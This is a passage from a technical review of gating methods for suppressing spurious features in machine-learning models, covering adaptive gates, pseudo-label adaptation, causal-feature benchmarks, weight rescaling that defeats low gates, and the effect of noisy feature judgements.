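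Both versions can use expert knowledge. If someone knows that certain features cause the label, the sigmoid version fixes those features' gates at 1 and computes only the others, while the subset version considers only subsets that include those features. Zuo and Wang tested this in simulations of the example above by requiring C₂ in every subset. The constraint lowered the error when the labels were very noisy and there were few environments or few observations in each. Otherwise it made little difference. These simulations used the subset version, so they provide little evidence about fixing sigmoid gates.

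The constraint can also do harm. If a genuine cause correlates with an unmeasured one in the pooled data, its learned weight includes part of the unmeasured cause's effect, and the model must keep that weight even where the correlation no longer holds. In hospital B, fixing C₂'s gate at 1 rules out the best pair of gates, and the lowest possible error with the same trained weights becomes 2.05.

### What the adaptive gates gained

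In the main simulation, the test environments shifted the mean of C₁ or added noise to C₂ or to X. The subset version had an average squared error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both features and 3.38 for always using C₂ alone. Choosing when to drop X therefore reduced the error by 0.18, much less than the 1.09 reduction from adding X to C₂ in the first place.

In the first of two applications to real data, each of 730 days in Washington was an environment, and the task was to predict bicycle rentals from four weather measurements. The subset version had an error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary least squares on all four measurements and 47.44 for invariant causal prediction, which keeps only features whose relation to the label passes a stability test. Invariant causal prediction found no stable subset, so it predicted rentals without any weather data.

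Only the second application tested the sigmoid gates on real data. The task was to predict income from 590 columns of census data, with 51 environments, mostly US states. The gates reduced the error by 0.4%, from 0.6165 for least squares to 0.6140. The standard deviation of the error across groups of held-out states was about 0.02, roughly eight times the improvement, so the result is hardly evidence that the gates helped.

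A more flexible model lets every weight in the predictor vary with the summary u. It did better on the bicycle data (30.37), about equally well on the income data (0.6134), and better in the main simulation (1.81), but its flexibility hurt it in other tests. When Zuo and Wang added eight irrelevant features to the simulation, its error rose to 3.02, while the subset version's rose only to 2.15. When a fixed summary of the census data replaced the learned one, its error in Alaska, which resembles no other state, was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for the gated model. A gate between 0 and 1 can shrink a weight but never enlarge or reverse it, so an unfamiliar summary can do only limited damage.

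Zuo and Wang also prove a guarantee for the subset version. The gap between the trained selector's expected error in a new environment and that of the best selector of its kind shrinks as the number of training environments and the number of observations from each increase. The proof assumes that the training and test environments are drawn at random from the same population. The guarantee is weak when there are few training environments. With 60 environments and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone is 32% of the largest possible squared error.

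### Relearning the spurious features from the core ones

A gate cannot reverse a weight, so when the colours of coloured MNIST are reversed, it can do no better than close. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) try to recover the accuracy lost by ignoring colour. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, fits a new classifier to the spurious features in each new environment, using predictions from the core features in place of labels.

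Training produces a set of stable features with a classifier on top, and a separate set of unstable features. The penalty from invariant risk minimisation encourages stability in the first set, and a second penalty discourages any dependence between the two sets once the label is known. The researchers then calibrate the stable classifier, so that predictions it makes with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. In the new environment the method works as follows:

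1. The stable classifier gives each unlabelled example a pseudo-label Ŷ.
2. A second classifier learns to predict Ŷ from the unstable features X_U.
3. A correction allows for the mistakes in the pseudo-labels:

   P(Y = 1 | X_U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

   where ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of correct pseudo-labels in classes 0 and 1. The algorithm estimates both from the stable classifier's own confidence.
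4. The final prediction adds the log odds from the two classifiers and subtracts the log odds of class 1 overall.

Suppose that red digits mostly belonged to class 1 in training, but that only 10% of them do in the new environment, where the classes are equally common. A shape classifier that is right 75% of the time puts 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of the red digits in class 1. The correction turns this into (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10, the true share, although nobody has supplied a label. For a red digit whose shape suggests class 1, the log odds are 1.10 − 2.20 = −1.10, which means a 25% chance of class 1. (The actual algorithm uses the stable classifier's probabilities instead of yes-or-no pseudo-labels, with the same correction.)

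The arithmetic works only if the shape classifier makes mistakes equally often on red and green digits of the same class. More generally, the stable and unstable features must be independent given the label. Eastwood and colleagues show why some such condition is necessary with an example in which two features are independent coin flips. In one world the label is 1 when both features are 1, and in another it is 1 when the first is 1 and the second is 0. The first feature predicts the label equally well in both worlds, and the unlabelled data are identical, but the second feature has opposite meanings in the two worlds.

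On coloured MNIST, where the two kinds of feature are independent given the label, adaptation raised test accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a model trained on labelled test data. Where colour carried no information, the method scored 69.2% and invariant risk minimisation 69.9%, so trying to use colour barely reduced accuracy. Correcting for wrong pseudo-labels raised accuracy after a single round of adaptation from 78.0% to 83.4%. The researchers chose the main training settings with labelled validation data from the test environment, which is common with this data set but would be impossible for a hospital with no labels.

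The gains on real images were smaller. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation raised accuracy on sketches from 69.7% to 71.8%, compared with 65.4% for standard training. On Camelyon17, the lymph-node images, it reached 90.3%, while standard training and invariant risk minimisation both reached 90.2%. Eastwood and colleagues found that a lower learning rate and earlier stopping had raised the accuracy of standard training there from around 70%. This also weakens the case for the gates of Pei and colleagues, which were less accurate on Camelyon17 than this tuned baseline and were compared with much weaker standard features. The two studies may have used different networks, but a well-tuned baseline could remove much of the gates' advantage.

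Sigmoid gates could train on the same pseudo-labels. In a linear model, they would restore the use of colour only in environments where colour correlates with the label in the same direction as in training.

### Do causes of the label predict better in new places?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the assumption that a model should rely only on the causes of the label. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had a natural division between familiar and new domains, such as racial groups in diabetes prediction. Using published research, they sorted each task's features by their causal relation to the label. In the diabetes task, they classed education and former smoking as causal, obesity as only "arguably causal" because insulin treatment can also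 raise a patient's weight, and high blood pressure as an effect.

In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. Using only causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between the two. In the five tasks with known effects of the label, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods, which could run on eight of the tasks, never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of features for each task. Only a few clearly beat the full set, all in a task about whether students answer questions correctly.

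This is partly because the causal sets were small. For hospital mortality they contained 5 of 7,491 features, and in seven of the tasks a model with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies in new domains for several of the same data sets. Boosted decision trees scored 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features, so nearly all the gain came from features that may well be causes. Three of the other four methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with the full set, although these averages come from randomly chosen settings rather than tuned models. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against relying on a narrow list of trusted features, but weaker evidence for keeping features that are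 plainly not causes.

Defenders of invariance reply that such tests leave out the kind of shift that invariance guards against. Nastl and Hardt describe the shifts in their data as natural, and in their simulations causal features did better only after a strong shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation, so a high score on them is not evidence of robustness to one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that good overall averages can hide harm from spurious correlations, and they search the test data for coherent subsets of examples where it occurs.

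The result changes when researchers reverse a shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, the study of text classifiers, found that invariant risk minimisation beat standard training by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine configurations when the shortcuts were reversed, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training set. A permanently closed gate involves a similar trade-off, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a reversal is.

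### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of non-causal features to hidden confounding, in which an unmeasured variable influences both the features and the label. If that variable's distribution differs between environments, the relation between the label and even a genuine cause will differ too, so the data may contain no invariant relation. In one of their simulations, the label rises with a feature inside every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs recovers the correct slope, and adding a feature that reflects the confounder improves the predictions further. In Zuo and Wang's example, the blood test X likewise stands in for an unmeasured cause.

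The wider claims in the paper have less support. Reddy and colleagues set out to prove that under hidden confounding a model should learn the relations specific to each environment. Writing φ for the features and E for the environment, and assuming that the features cause the label, they use two inequalities about mutual information:

I(φ; E | Y) ≥ I(φ; E) and I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ).

By a standard identity, I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) equals I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ). The first inequality bounds this difference above by zero and the second bounds it below by zero, so both can hold only when it is zero. This requires that knowing the environment not change how much information the features give about the label, but a hidden confounder usually changes it.

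The paper also estimates I(Y; E | φ) for eight data sets as evidence of hidden confounding in real data. Its estimate for diabetes, 2.13, is too high, because a yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit of information.

In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues offer a related reason why boosted trees do well on tabular data, which is that boosting can infer stable environments by itself. If so, a standard method without gates may provide some of the benefit of adaptive gates.

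### What adaptive gates need

The feature must mislead in some of the training environments. When Zuo and Wang trained on environments without perturbations, their method never learned to drop X, and its error was 2.42, the same as when X was always kept. But the shifts in training can be milder than those in use. Training with perturbations up to half the maximum test strength gave an error of 2.10, as good as training with the full range. In the biased MRI training set of Won and colleagues, the feature would never mislead, since its pairing has no exceptions, so the set would not meet the requirement.

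The method also needs enough data to learn the rule. With five observations per environment and very noisy labels, adapting gave an error of 3.96, while always keeping X gave 3.34. Once trained, the method needs a batch of unlabelled inputs, so it cannot be used for the first patient in a new clinic, and a small batch gives an unreliable summary. Stable Feature Boosting also needs such a batch, as well as a well-calibrated classifier on features that are in fact stable.

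Finally, the summary has to include a statistic that changes with the shift. When it contained only the standard deviation of C₂, which does not change when X becomes noisy, the error was 2.36, slightly worse than never adapting. A field-strength gate would have a similar problem if the summary contained only the share of 3-tesla scans. That share can stay the same while the association between field strength and tumours disappears, so the summary would also need the correlation between field strength and the appearance of the lesion.

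Some shifts require different gates but look the same in any summary of the inputs. In the worked example, hospital B's laboratory adds noise of variance 8 to X. Suppose that in hospital C the laboratory is as precise as in training, but the patients vary more, which adds the same variance to C₁. The inputs C₂ and X then have the same distribution in both hospitals. Keeping X raises the error from 2.0 to 3.5 in hospital B and lowers it from 10.0 to 3.5 in hospital C, so no gate computed from unlabelled inputs can be right in both, however large the batch. Someone who knows whether the laboratory or the patients changed could choose correctly.

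## Does a nearly closed gate remove the feature's influence?

Whether statistics, people or unlabelled data determine its value, a gate only multiplies a feature by a number. A low value is useful only if the feature then has little effect on the prediction. In a trained model the effect may still be large, because the weights after the gate can grow and cancel the reduction.

### How later weights cancel a gate

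In a linear model, a feature x with gate g and weight w adds w · g · x to the output. Its real influence is the effective weight,

β = w · g.

A gate of 0.02 followed by a weight of 50 gives the same predictions as a fully open gate followed by a weight of 1. The task loss depends only on β, the product of the gate and the weight, while the gate penalty λcg depends only on g. Training can therefore halve the gate and double the weight, which halves the penalty without changing any prediction. Repeating this moves the penalty towards 0 while the feature keeps all its influence.

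The same exchange is possible between a gate and the first layer of a neural network. In *SWIM*, Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained sigmoid gates on the state variables of simulated robots, with a penalty on the sum of the gates. The penalty does not cover the first-layer weights, so shrinking the gates and enlarging those weights would lower the penalty without changing the predictions. When they reuse the trained gates to train another model, Hu and colleagues warn against standardising the variables again after the gate, because dividing by the standard deviation would restore the original scale, whatever the gate's value.

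Some evidence suggests that trained classifiers undo such scaling. Chroma-VAE, an earlier method, compresses images into latents, discards the latents meant to hold the shortcut, and classifies from the rest. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) found that Chroma-VAE's robustness largely disappeared when they replaced its nearest-neighbour classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network. They argue that the remaining latents still contain the shortcut, but at a smaller scale. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares distances, so a small-scale feature hardly affects it, but a classifier with trained weights can enlarge the feature again.

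A weight w can grow to compensate for a nearly closed gate, but this takes time. With the gate held at g, plain gradient descent on w changes the effective weight gw at g² times the rate it would with the gate fully open, so at g = 0.02 the change is 2,500 times slower. Adam's steps in w do not shrink with the gate, but at 0.001 per update, w still needs about 50,000 updates to reach 50, which gives an effective weight of 1 at g = 0.02. Weights can compensate more easily while the gate is still closing.

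### What weight decay changes

Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that makes large weights expensive. Adding μw² to the loss, and writing w as β/g, gives the total cost of keeping an effective weight of β:

λcg + μβ²/g².

Lowering the gate reduces the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives the cheapest gate,

g = (2μβ²/λc)^(1/3).

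At this gate the weight decay costs exactly half as much as the gate penalty, so the combined cost is

(3/2)λcg = (3/2)(λc)^(2/3)(2μ)^(1/3)|β|^(2/3).

This holds while the formula gives a gate below 1, which means 2μβ² < λc. For larger effective weights, the gate is practically open, and the feature's penalty is a constant λc plus ordinary weight decay of μβ².

The table shows the result for β = 1 and λc = 0.1.

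| Weight decay μ | Gate | Weight after the gate | Effective weight | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.088 |
| 0.0001 | 0.13 | 7.9 | 1 | 0.019 |
| 0 | approaches 0 | grows without limit | 1 | approaches 0 |

The feature has the same influence in every row. Someone who saw only the gates would conclude that the first model had kept more than half of the feature and the second had discarded nearly all of it.

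The gate penalty still has an effect, but it now acts as a penalty on |β|^(2/3). This penalty is steep near zero and flattens as β grows, so it pushes weak features toward zero and puts little pressure on strong ones. That is a drawback for a method aimed at shortcuts, which are often strong. The judgement signal is also weaker, because doubling c raises the combined penalty by only 59%.

In the invented MRI example, a λ of 0.92 was enough to shut the field-strength gate when only the gate could change. Now suppose the weight after the gate also trains, with μ = 0.01, so that the task loss is 0.04 + 0.46(1 − β)². At λ = 0.92, the total loss is lowest with a gate of 0.22, a weight of about 3.2 and an effective weight of 0.68. The gate is about four fifths closed, but two thirds of the feature's influence remains. Removing field strength gives the lowest total loss only if λ is above about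 1.56, or above 15.6 if μ is 0.0001.

### Gates without a sigmoid

Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, proved a closely related result for gates that can take any real value. They write each weight, or group of weights, as a product of D factors,

β = w · γ₁ · γ₂ ⋯ γ_(D−1),

and apply ordinary weight decay to all of them, (μ/D)(w² + γ₁² + … + γ²_(D−1)). For a given product, this sum is smallest when all the factors have the same size, |β|^(1/D), and it then equals μ|β|^(2/D). Kolb and colleagues proved that training with the factors and training with the penalty μ|β|^(2/D) have the same local minima.

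One gate (D = 2) gives a penalty on |β|, the lasso penalty that statisticians use to select features. Two gates (D = 3) give a penalty on |β|^(2/3), the same as a sigmoid gate with weight decay. They match because a sigmoid gate g can be split into two factors with γ₁γ₂ = g. The smallest possible value of γ₁² + γ₂² is then 2g, so a penalty proportional to g has the same effect as weight decay on the two factors.

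In D-Gating, a gate's final size indicates the feature's influence once the factors are balanced, because it then equals |β|^(1/D). With D = 3, for example, a gate of 0.1 means an effective weight of 0.001. In the idealised limit of very small training steps, the differences between the factors' squares shrink in proportion to e^(−4μt/D), where t is the training time, so they never shrink without weight decay (μ = 0). A sigmoid gate's value depends on c as well as on β. A trusted feature with c = 0 has a gate near 1 however small its effective weight, so comparing its gate with a penalised feature's is misleading.

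Kolb and colleagues compared their gates with two established feature-selection methods on six data sets. The gates with D = 3 and D = 4 were more accurate than the established methods at almost every number of features kept, but those with D = 2 were often less accurate. These tests used the same penalty for every feature, so they are better evidence about the value of the 2/3 power for discarding weak features than about suppressing spurious ones.

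### A low gate on the most important feature

In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tested whether gates show which features matter. They simulated brain recordings with a model that has four physiological parameters, summarised each recording with seven features, and trained a network to infer the parameters. A small additional network computed a sigmoid gate for each feature. As a benchmark, they removed each feature in turn and retrained the whole system.

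Removing total signal power lowered the variance explained by 0.21, five times as much as removing any other feature. Yet this feature had the lowest gate-based score of the seven, 0.34. The score is the gate value multiplied by the feature's absolute value. Dominant frequency scored 0.59, although removing it lowered the variance explained by only 0.012. Over nine training runs, the rank correlation between the score and the drop in variance explained averaged −0.61. It was −0.30 for the gate values alone, so the size of the features explains only part of the disagreement.

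The gated model explained 79.2% of the variance and the ungated one 79.1%. Models without total signal power were far less accurate, so the gated model must have been using the feature despite its low gate. Deshmukh and colleagues did not establish what the gate values reflected. Rescaling probably explains part of this, but the gates also varied with the input and had no penalty, so they could have carried information themselves.

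### When weight decay closes too many gates

Weight decay can also cause the opposite fault. In the original design for hard concrete gates, the decay on each weight is multiplied by π_j, the probability that its gate is open:

μ Σ π_j w_j².

Training can reduce this term by shrinking the weights or by closing the gates. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) noticed the problem because they had set an exact target. They trained large image networks and required about 30% of the gates in each layer to close, but about 60% closed in the first gated layer.

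They fix this by treating π_j as a constant when computing the gradient of this term. Weight decay then shrinks the weights but has no direct effect on the gates. About 30% of the gates closed, as intended. They also had to raise the learning rate for the gates, because the gates barely moved at the original rate.

Multiplying the decay on w_j by π_j adds μw_j² to the penalty for opening gate j. A core feature with c = 0 and a large weight would then be penalized for opening its gate, although nobody had judged it spurious. Decaying w_j without the factor π_j avoids this loophole but brings back the opposite pressure, since a feature can keep the same influence with a smaller decay penalty by opening its gate. Excluding the gate logits from weight decay is also sensible, because decay would pull every gate towards 0.5.

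### Hidden features that a small change can restore

So far, the feature's influence has survived because the weights grew during training. Even if a model's output stops responding to a feature, information about the feature may remain in the network, where later training could use it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using autoencoders small enough to trace every feature.

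Each input has 16 features. A feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and then has a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses the input x to four numbers and reconstructs it:

h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Sixteen features have to share four dimensions, so they overlap. In the main experiment the researchers gave two of them, A and B, exactly opposite directions in h. This kind of arrangement can also arise by itself. When they let networks choose their own directions, A and B were nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs with independent features, and in 116 of 240 when A and B never occurred together.

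After ordinary training, they suppressed B by minimising

(1/16) Σ (x̂_i − x_i)² + x̂_B².

Training updated the decoder U and the biases b but left the encoder E fixed. The extra term outweighs B's reconstruction error by 16 to 1, so ideally B's output shrinks to 1/17 of its normal size. As a comparison, Samanta and colleagues multiplied B's output by 1/17 directly, which has the same effect as a gate of 0.06. They measured how well B's output ranks inputs with B above inputs without it. The AUC was 0.853 before and after the scaling, because multiplying every output by the same positive number cannot change their order.

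Training even reduced B's output to zero for almost every input. To test whether the information was still accessible, the researchers restored one number, B's bias, to a value saved before suppression. As a control, they replaced the ReLU on B's output with an absolute value, which also makes the output larger. The table gives averages over 100 networks, with the mean squared error of B's output in the last two columns.

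| Change to the suppressed network | AUC for B | Error when B is present | Error when B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.001 |

Restoring the bias and taking the absolute value reduce the error on inputs that contain B by about the same amount, so both would look like recoveries if tested only on those inputs. But only restoring the bias distinguishes inputs with B from inputs without it. With the absolute value, the output is larger for A than for B, because A pushes the hidden score further below zero. Restoring the bias also recovers B only partly. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored networks detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

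The effect of restoring the bias depends on the network. With an extra trainable layer, restoring it raised the AUC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007 but left the AUC at 0.851, so there was nothing to recover. In 30 networks that had learned their own directions, the AUC was 0.795 before suppression, 0.540 after it and 0.658 with the bias restored.

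### When the earlier layers can change too

The encoder was fixed in these experiments, which guaranteed that information about B stayed in h. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's column in E fell from 0.2 to 0.002, and restoring the bias no longer worked (AUC 0.501).

To find the cause, they took networks with B already suppressed, unfroze the encoder and trained on different parts of the loss. They then trained two probes, one linear and one using decision trees, as separate classifiers to detect B from h. The probe figures are AUCs.

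| Further training | Length of B's column | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always 0 | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training on the other outputs caused most of the reduction in B's influence. B was independent of the remaining features, so its signal only disturbed their reconstruction, and training shrank it. For a simplified model, the researchers proved that a contribution v from B adds (σ²/n)vᵀHv to the loss on the other outputs, where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to v.

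Even then, some information about B remained. The linear probe was close to chance, but the tree probe still reached 0.718. Adding noise of 10% of the typical hidden activity reduced the tree probe's score to 0.506, so the remaining signal was faint and easily disrupted. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost a feature.

This shrinking may not carry over to spurious features. A spurious feature correlates with the label in training, and often with core features too, so its signal can help the other outputs instead of disturbing them. Samanta and colleagues say their proof does not cover correlated features. They also use tiny networks, suppress the feature with a loss on an output rather than with a gate, and recover it using a bias saved from an earlier version of the network. Their experiments show that a suppressed feature can remain recoverable, but not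 how often this happens in large models.

### Inner features and raw inputs

A gate inside a network suppresses a feature only at the point where it is applied. Earlier layers may still compute the spurious feature, and other latents or connections may carry it past the gate. A small change during later fine-tuning could then restore its influence. This matters in medicine, where a hospital may retrain a model on its own patients' data long after the developers have checked the gates.

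Multiplying a raw input by exactly 0, however, removes it completely if it reaches the model only through its gate. If the input is a column of patient records, the model sees the same value for every patient, so no bias, probe or later training of the weights can recover the column. The results of Samanta and colleagues do not apply in this case. Another column may still contain the same information.

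A gate must be exactly 0 to remove a feature's influence. A plain sigmoid gate of 0.001 shrinks the column's scale but keeps almost all its information, because computers store numbers with a fixed number of significant digits at almost any scale. A later weight of 1,000 then restores the original feature.

### Ways to make a low gate count

A hard cut-off after training can set gates to exactly zero, but it is difficult to choose which gates to cut. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the feature at μ = 0.0001, where its gate is 0.13, and keep it at μ = 0.01, where its gate is 0.58, although its effective weight is 1 in both models. It is better to rank features by effective weight, remove those judged spurious regardless of their gate values, and then retrain the rest of the model.

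Another remedy is to limit the size of the later weights. If the vector of weights leaving each gated feature must have length 1, the effective weight in a linear model cannot exceed the gate. In a deep network, later layers could still amplify the neurons that carry the feature, so they need the same limit. Freezing the later weights is simpler, and the gated information bottleneck does this by fixing its classifier, but a frozen classifier cannot learn to use core features better once the shortcut is gone. Hu and colleagues instead freeze the gates and use them as weights in a formula for the distance between two robot states. No trainable weight multiplies the gated variables in this formula, but the gate values still come from training in which rescaling was possible.

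The penalty could also apply to the effective weight, as λc|w|g instead of λcg. Halving the gate and doubling the weight would then leave the penalty unchanged. In a linear model, this is a lasso penalty with a separate strength for each feature, and the gate becomes unnecessary.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ShuffleGate*, change what the gate does. Their work is on recommender systems, where they describe rescaling as "gate-weight entanglement" and blame it for gates that stay at middling values. Their gate mixes the feature z with a shuffled copy z̃, which takes its values from other examples in the same batch:

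z* = g · z + (1 − g) · z̃.

A closed gate thus replaces the feature with values that look normal but say nothing about the current example. Enlarging the weight after the gate no longer helps, because it enlarges the shuffled part equally. If the feature and its copy are independent and have the same variance, the share of the feature's variance that a linear model can recover from z* is

g² / (g² + (1 − g)²).

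This is 99% at a gate value of 0.9, 50% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.1. With an ordinary gate, it would be 100% at all three values.

Huang and colleagues report gate values below 0.001 for redundant features and well above 0.5 for useful ones. On advertising data with 39 features, they kept a quarter of the features, retrained, and reached an AUC of 0.784, compared with 0.774 for the best method with ordinary gates and 0.801 for a model with all the features. When they kept half the features, the AUC gap between the two kinds of gate was only 0.001. The gated model's accuracy during training closely predicted its accuracy after pruning, which suggests that it had stopped using the features with closed gates.

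All these tests used a uniform penalty and test data of the same kind as the training data, so ShuffleGate would keep a strong shortcut such as field strength. Weighting its penalty by c_j would be easy and would remove the benefit of rescaling, but the experiments do not cover this combination.

Pal and colleagues use noise in a similar way, but without a trained gate. During training they add random noise to each latent in proportion to its correlation with the label, assuming that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do. They also penalise any resulting change in the output. On coloured MNIST with colour and label perfectly paired in training, their classifier scored 70.3% when the colours were mostly reversed, while standard training scored 0%. Equal noise on every latent did not help. On photographs of waterbirds with bird type and background perfectly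 paired in training, worst-group accuracy rose only from 23.9% to 31.0%. They attribute the small gain to the difficulty of isolating the background in a few latents. Their method also shares a risk with Alignment-Gated Suppression, since the feature most strongly correlated with the label may be the core one.

### Measuring real influence

For a linear model, the simplest check is to report w · g instead of g. For other models, a direct test is to shuffle the feature's values among held-out examples, with the gates and weights fixed. The change in the predictions shows how much the model uses the feature. In a linear model with a feature of variance 1, the average squared change is 2β², so it would be 2 for both models in the worked example, even though their gates are 0.58 and 0.13. The test needs labels only to measure accuracy.

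Permuting one feature can miss copies of it elsewhere. If ten latents carry the field strength, permuting one may have little effect. A better test in that case is to alter the attribute in the input itself, for example by putting the same bird on a different background, or to permute all the suspected latents together. Permutation can also create combinations that never occur, such as one patient's age paired with another's medical history, and the model's response to these may not reflect its normal behaviour.

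Deshmukh and colleagues' benchmark, retraining without the feature, measures how necessary the feature is for the task. If another feature can replace it, accuracy may not fall even if the original model used the removed feature heavily. The method also requires a full training run for every feature. The most relevant test for a spurious feature is accuracy on examples where its usual relation to the label is absent or reversed, such as the 150 unpaired patients in the MRI study.

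None of these tests shows whether the influence could return. To check, a developer can briefly retrain the layers after the gate and then repeat the permutation test. If the developer instead tries to restore the feature by changing a bias, the test should include inputs without the feature, because the absolute-value control raised the output mainly for the wrong inputs.

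## What errors in the judgement do to the gates

Even when a gate removes a feature completely, its usefulness depends on the judgement that closed it. A judge, whether a statistic, a person or a language model, can make three kinds of error. It can flag a useful feature, so that the penalty falls on evidence the model needs. It can miss a spurious feature, so that no penalty pushes that feature's gate to close. Its verdict on the same feature can also change between training batches, which affects the gate because the gate responds to each batch in turn rather than to the average.

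### A judge that is right nine times out of ten

Suppose 20 of a model's 100 features are spurious, and the judge flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 18 spurious features and 8 useful ones. If the gate on every flagged feature closes, nearly a third of the 26 closed gates are on useful features, and the gates on 2 spurious features stay open.

The share of closed gates that are mistakes grows as spurious features become rarer. Among 10,000 latents of which 50 are spurious, the same judge would flag 45 spurious latents and 995 useful ones, so 96% of the closed gates would be mistakes. A language model that judges every latent in a large autoencoder faces roughly this problem. SHIFT avoided it by asking a person about only the 67 latents with the largest effects.

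The two missed features can also do disproportionate damage. If all 20 spurious features are copies of one shortcut, each with as much independent noise as signal, a linear model can recover 95% of the shortcut's variance from all 20 and 67% from just two. Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, acknowledge the related problem that when training suppresses only some of a model's shortcuts, the model may rely more on the rest.

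### Why a larger λ does not fix the errors

With a soft penalty, a flagged gate closes only while λc_j exceeds m_j, the reduction in task loss per unit of opening. For a shortcut, m_j can be large. The table gives invented values of m for the 26 flagged features, all with c = 1, under the assumptions that features contribute independently, m stays constant as a gate moves, and later weights cannot grow to compensate.

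| λ | 15 weak shortcuts (m = 0.02) | 3 strong shortcuts (m = 0.30) | 6 weak useful features (m = 0.02) | 2 strong useful features (m = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | open | open | open | open |
| 0.05 | shut | open | shut | open |
| 0.20 | shut | open | shut | shut |
| 0.40 | shut | shut | shut | shut |

At λ = 0.05, 15 of the 18 flagged shortcuts are shut. All 18 together reduce the training loss by 1.20, and the three that remain open account for 0.90 of that, so the model keeps three quarters of what it gained from the flagged shortcuts. Only a λ above 0.30 shuts these three, and at that level all eight useful features are shut too. The two shortcuts that the judge missed have c = 0 and stay open at any λ.

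The soft penalty has the advantage that, at λ = 0.05, the training data correctly outweigh the judgement on the two strong useful features. However, they also outweigh it on the three strong shortcuts. Hard gates would shut all 26, losing two more useful features than the soft gates at λ = 0.05 but removing the shortcuts that matter most. If strong shortcuts are the main worry, it is better to follow the judge's decisions and work on making them more accurate.

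### A verdict that changes from batch to batch

Some judgement signals are statistics that the training program recomputes for every batch. They can jump when a batch contains few examples of some group.

Suppose opening the gate on a useful feature reduces the task loss by a constant 0.1 per unit of opening. λ is 0.5, and training uses plain gradient descent with the same unrealistically large learning rate of 5 as in the earlier table of gate updates. The statistic gives c = 10 in one batch in every hundred and c = 0 in the others. The average penalty is 0.05 per unit of opening, half the benefit, so the gate should open.

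If the false alarm comes in the first batch, it lowers the logit from 0 to about −6.1. The sigmoid is so flat there that the next 99 batches raise the logit by only about 0.1 before another alarm arrives. The gate recovers a little over the following rounds, but as the slope increases, each alarm lowers it more. The gate eventually swings between about 0.02 and 0.06 and never opens.

If the first alarm comes in the hundredth batch instead, the gate has already reached 0.98. The sigmoid is flat at that end too, so the alarm lowers the gate only to 0.96, and the gate stays open from then on. The two cases have the same feature and the same average signal, and differ only in timing.

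Adam makes such jumps unlikely. At its default settings, one isolated gradient spike moves the logit by about 0.03 at most. But the spike also raises the running average of squared gradients, which shortens later steps towards the right value.

A rule against reopening gates makes temporary errors permanent. The stricter mask in the gated information bottleneck of Alesiani and colleagues has this rule. Suppose each check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly marking a useful feature as spurious, and one such error closes its gate for good. After 100 checks, each useful feature has a 63% chance of being lost, so on average 51 of the 80 in the example are gone. If each gate simply followed the latest check, fewer than one of the 80 would be wrongly shut at any moment, on average. The rule does help remove spurious features that a single check misses, since a judge that catches a spurious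 feature 90% of the time misses it twice in a row only 1% of the time.

### Measured effects of noisy judgements

A direct test would corrupt a growing share of the judgements used to train sigmoid gates, then measure the gates and the model's accuracy. None of the studies below does this. *FiLoRA* is the only one with learned gates, and it does not vary the noise. The others vary the noise in similar signals.

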